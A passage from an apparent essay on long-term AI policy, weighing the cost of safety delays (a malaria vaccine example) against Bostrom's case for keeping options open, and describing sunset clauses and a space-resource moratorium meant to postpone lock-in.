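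The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports extra precautions against irreversible harm, but stresses that precautions can also cause such harm. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If an AI system could design a vaccine that halved this number, a two-year delay for safety checks would result in about 600,000 additional deaths. Those deaths would be irreversible, even though humanity would recover. On Bostrom's time scale, by contrast, a delay of several million years in reaching a good future is brief. How much delay is acceptable therefore depends on how much weight we give people alive today.

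Bostrom also wants to keep options open because people today may be wrong about what a good future would be. Later generations should be able to recognise what is valuable and change course. This approach avoids having to decide now whose standard determines what counts as a loss. But it favours leaving some questions undecided, which people suffering under present arrangements may reasonably resent.

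*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes several ways to postpone lock-in, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that make major international laws lapse unless governments approve them again. Such clauses could also work within a country. In the earlier example of a nation that let AI govern it and raise its children, a law that expired after five years would have forced a vote while about 55% of voters still wanted people to take back that work.
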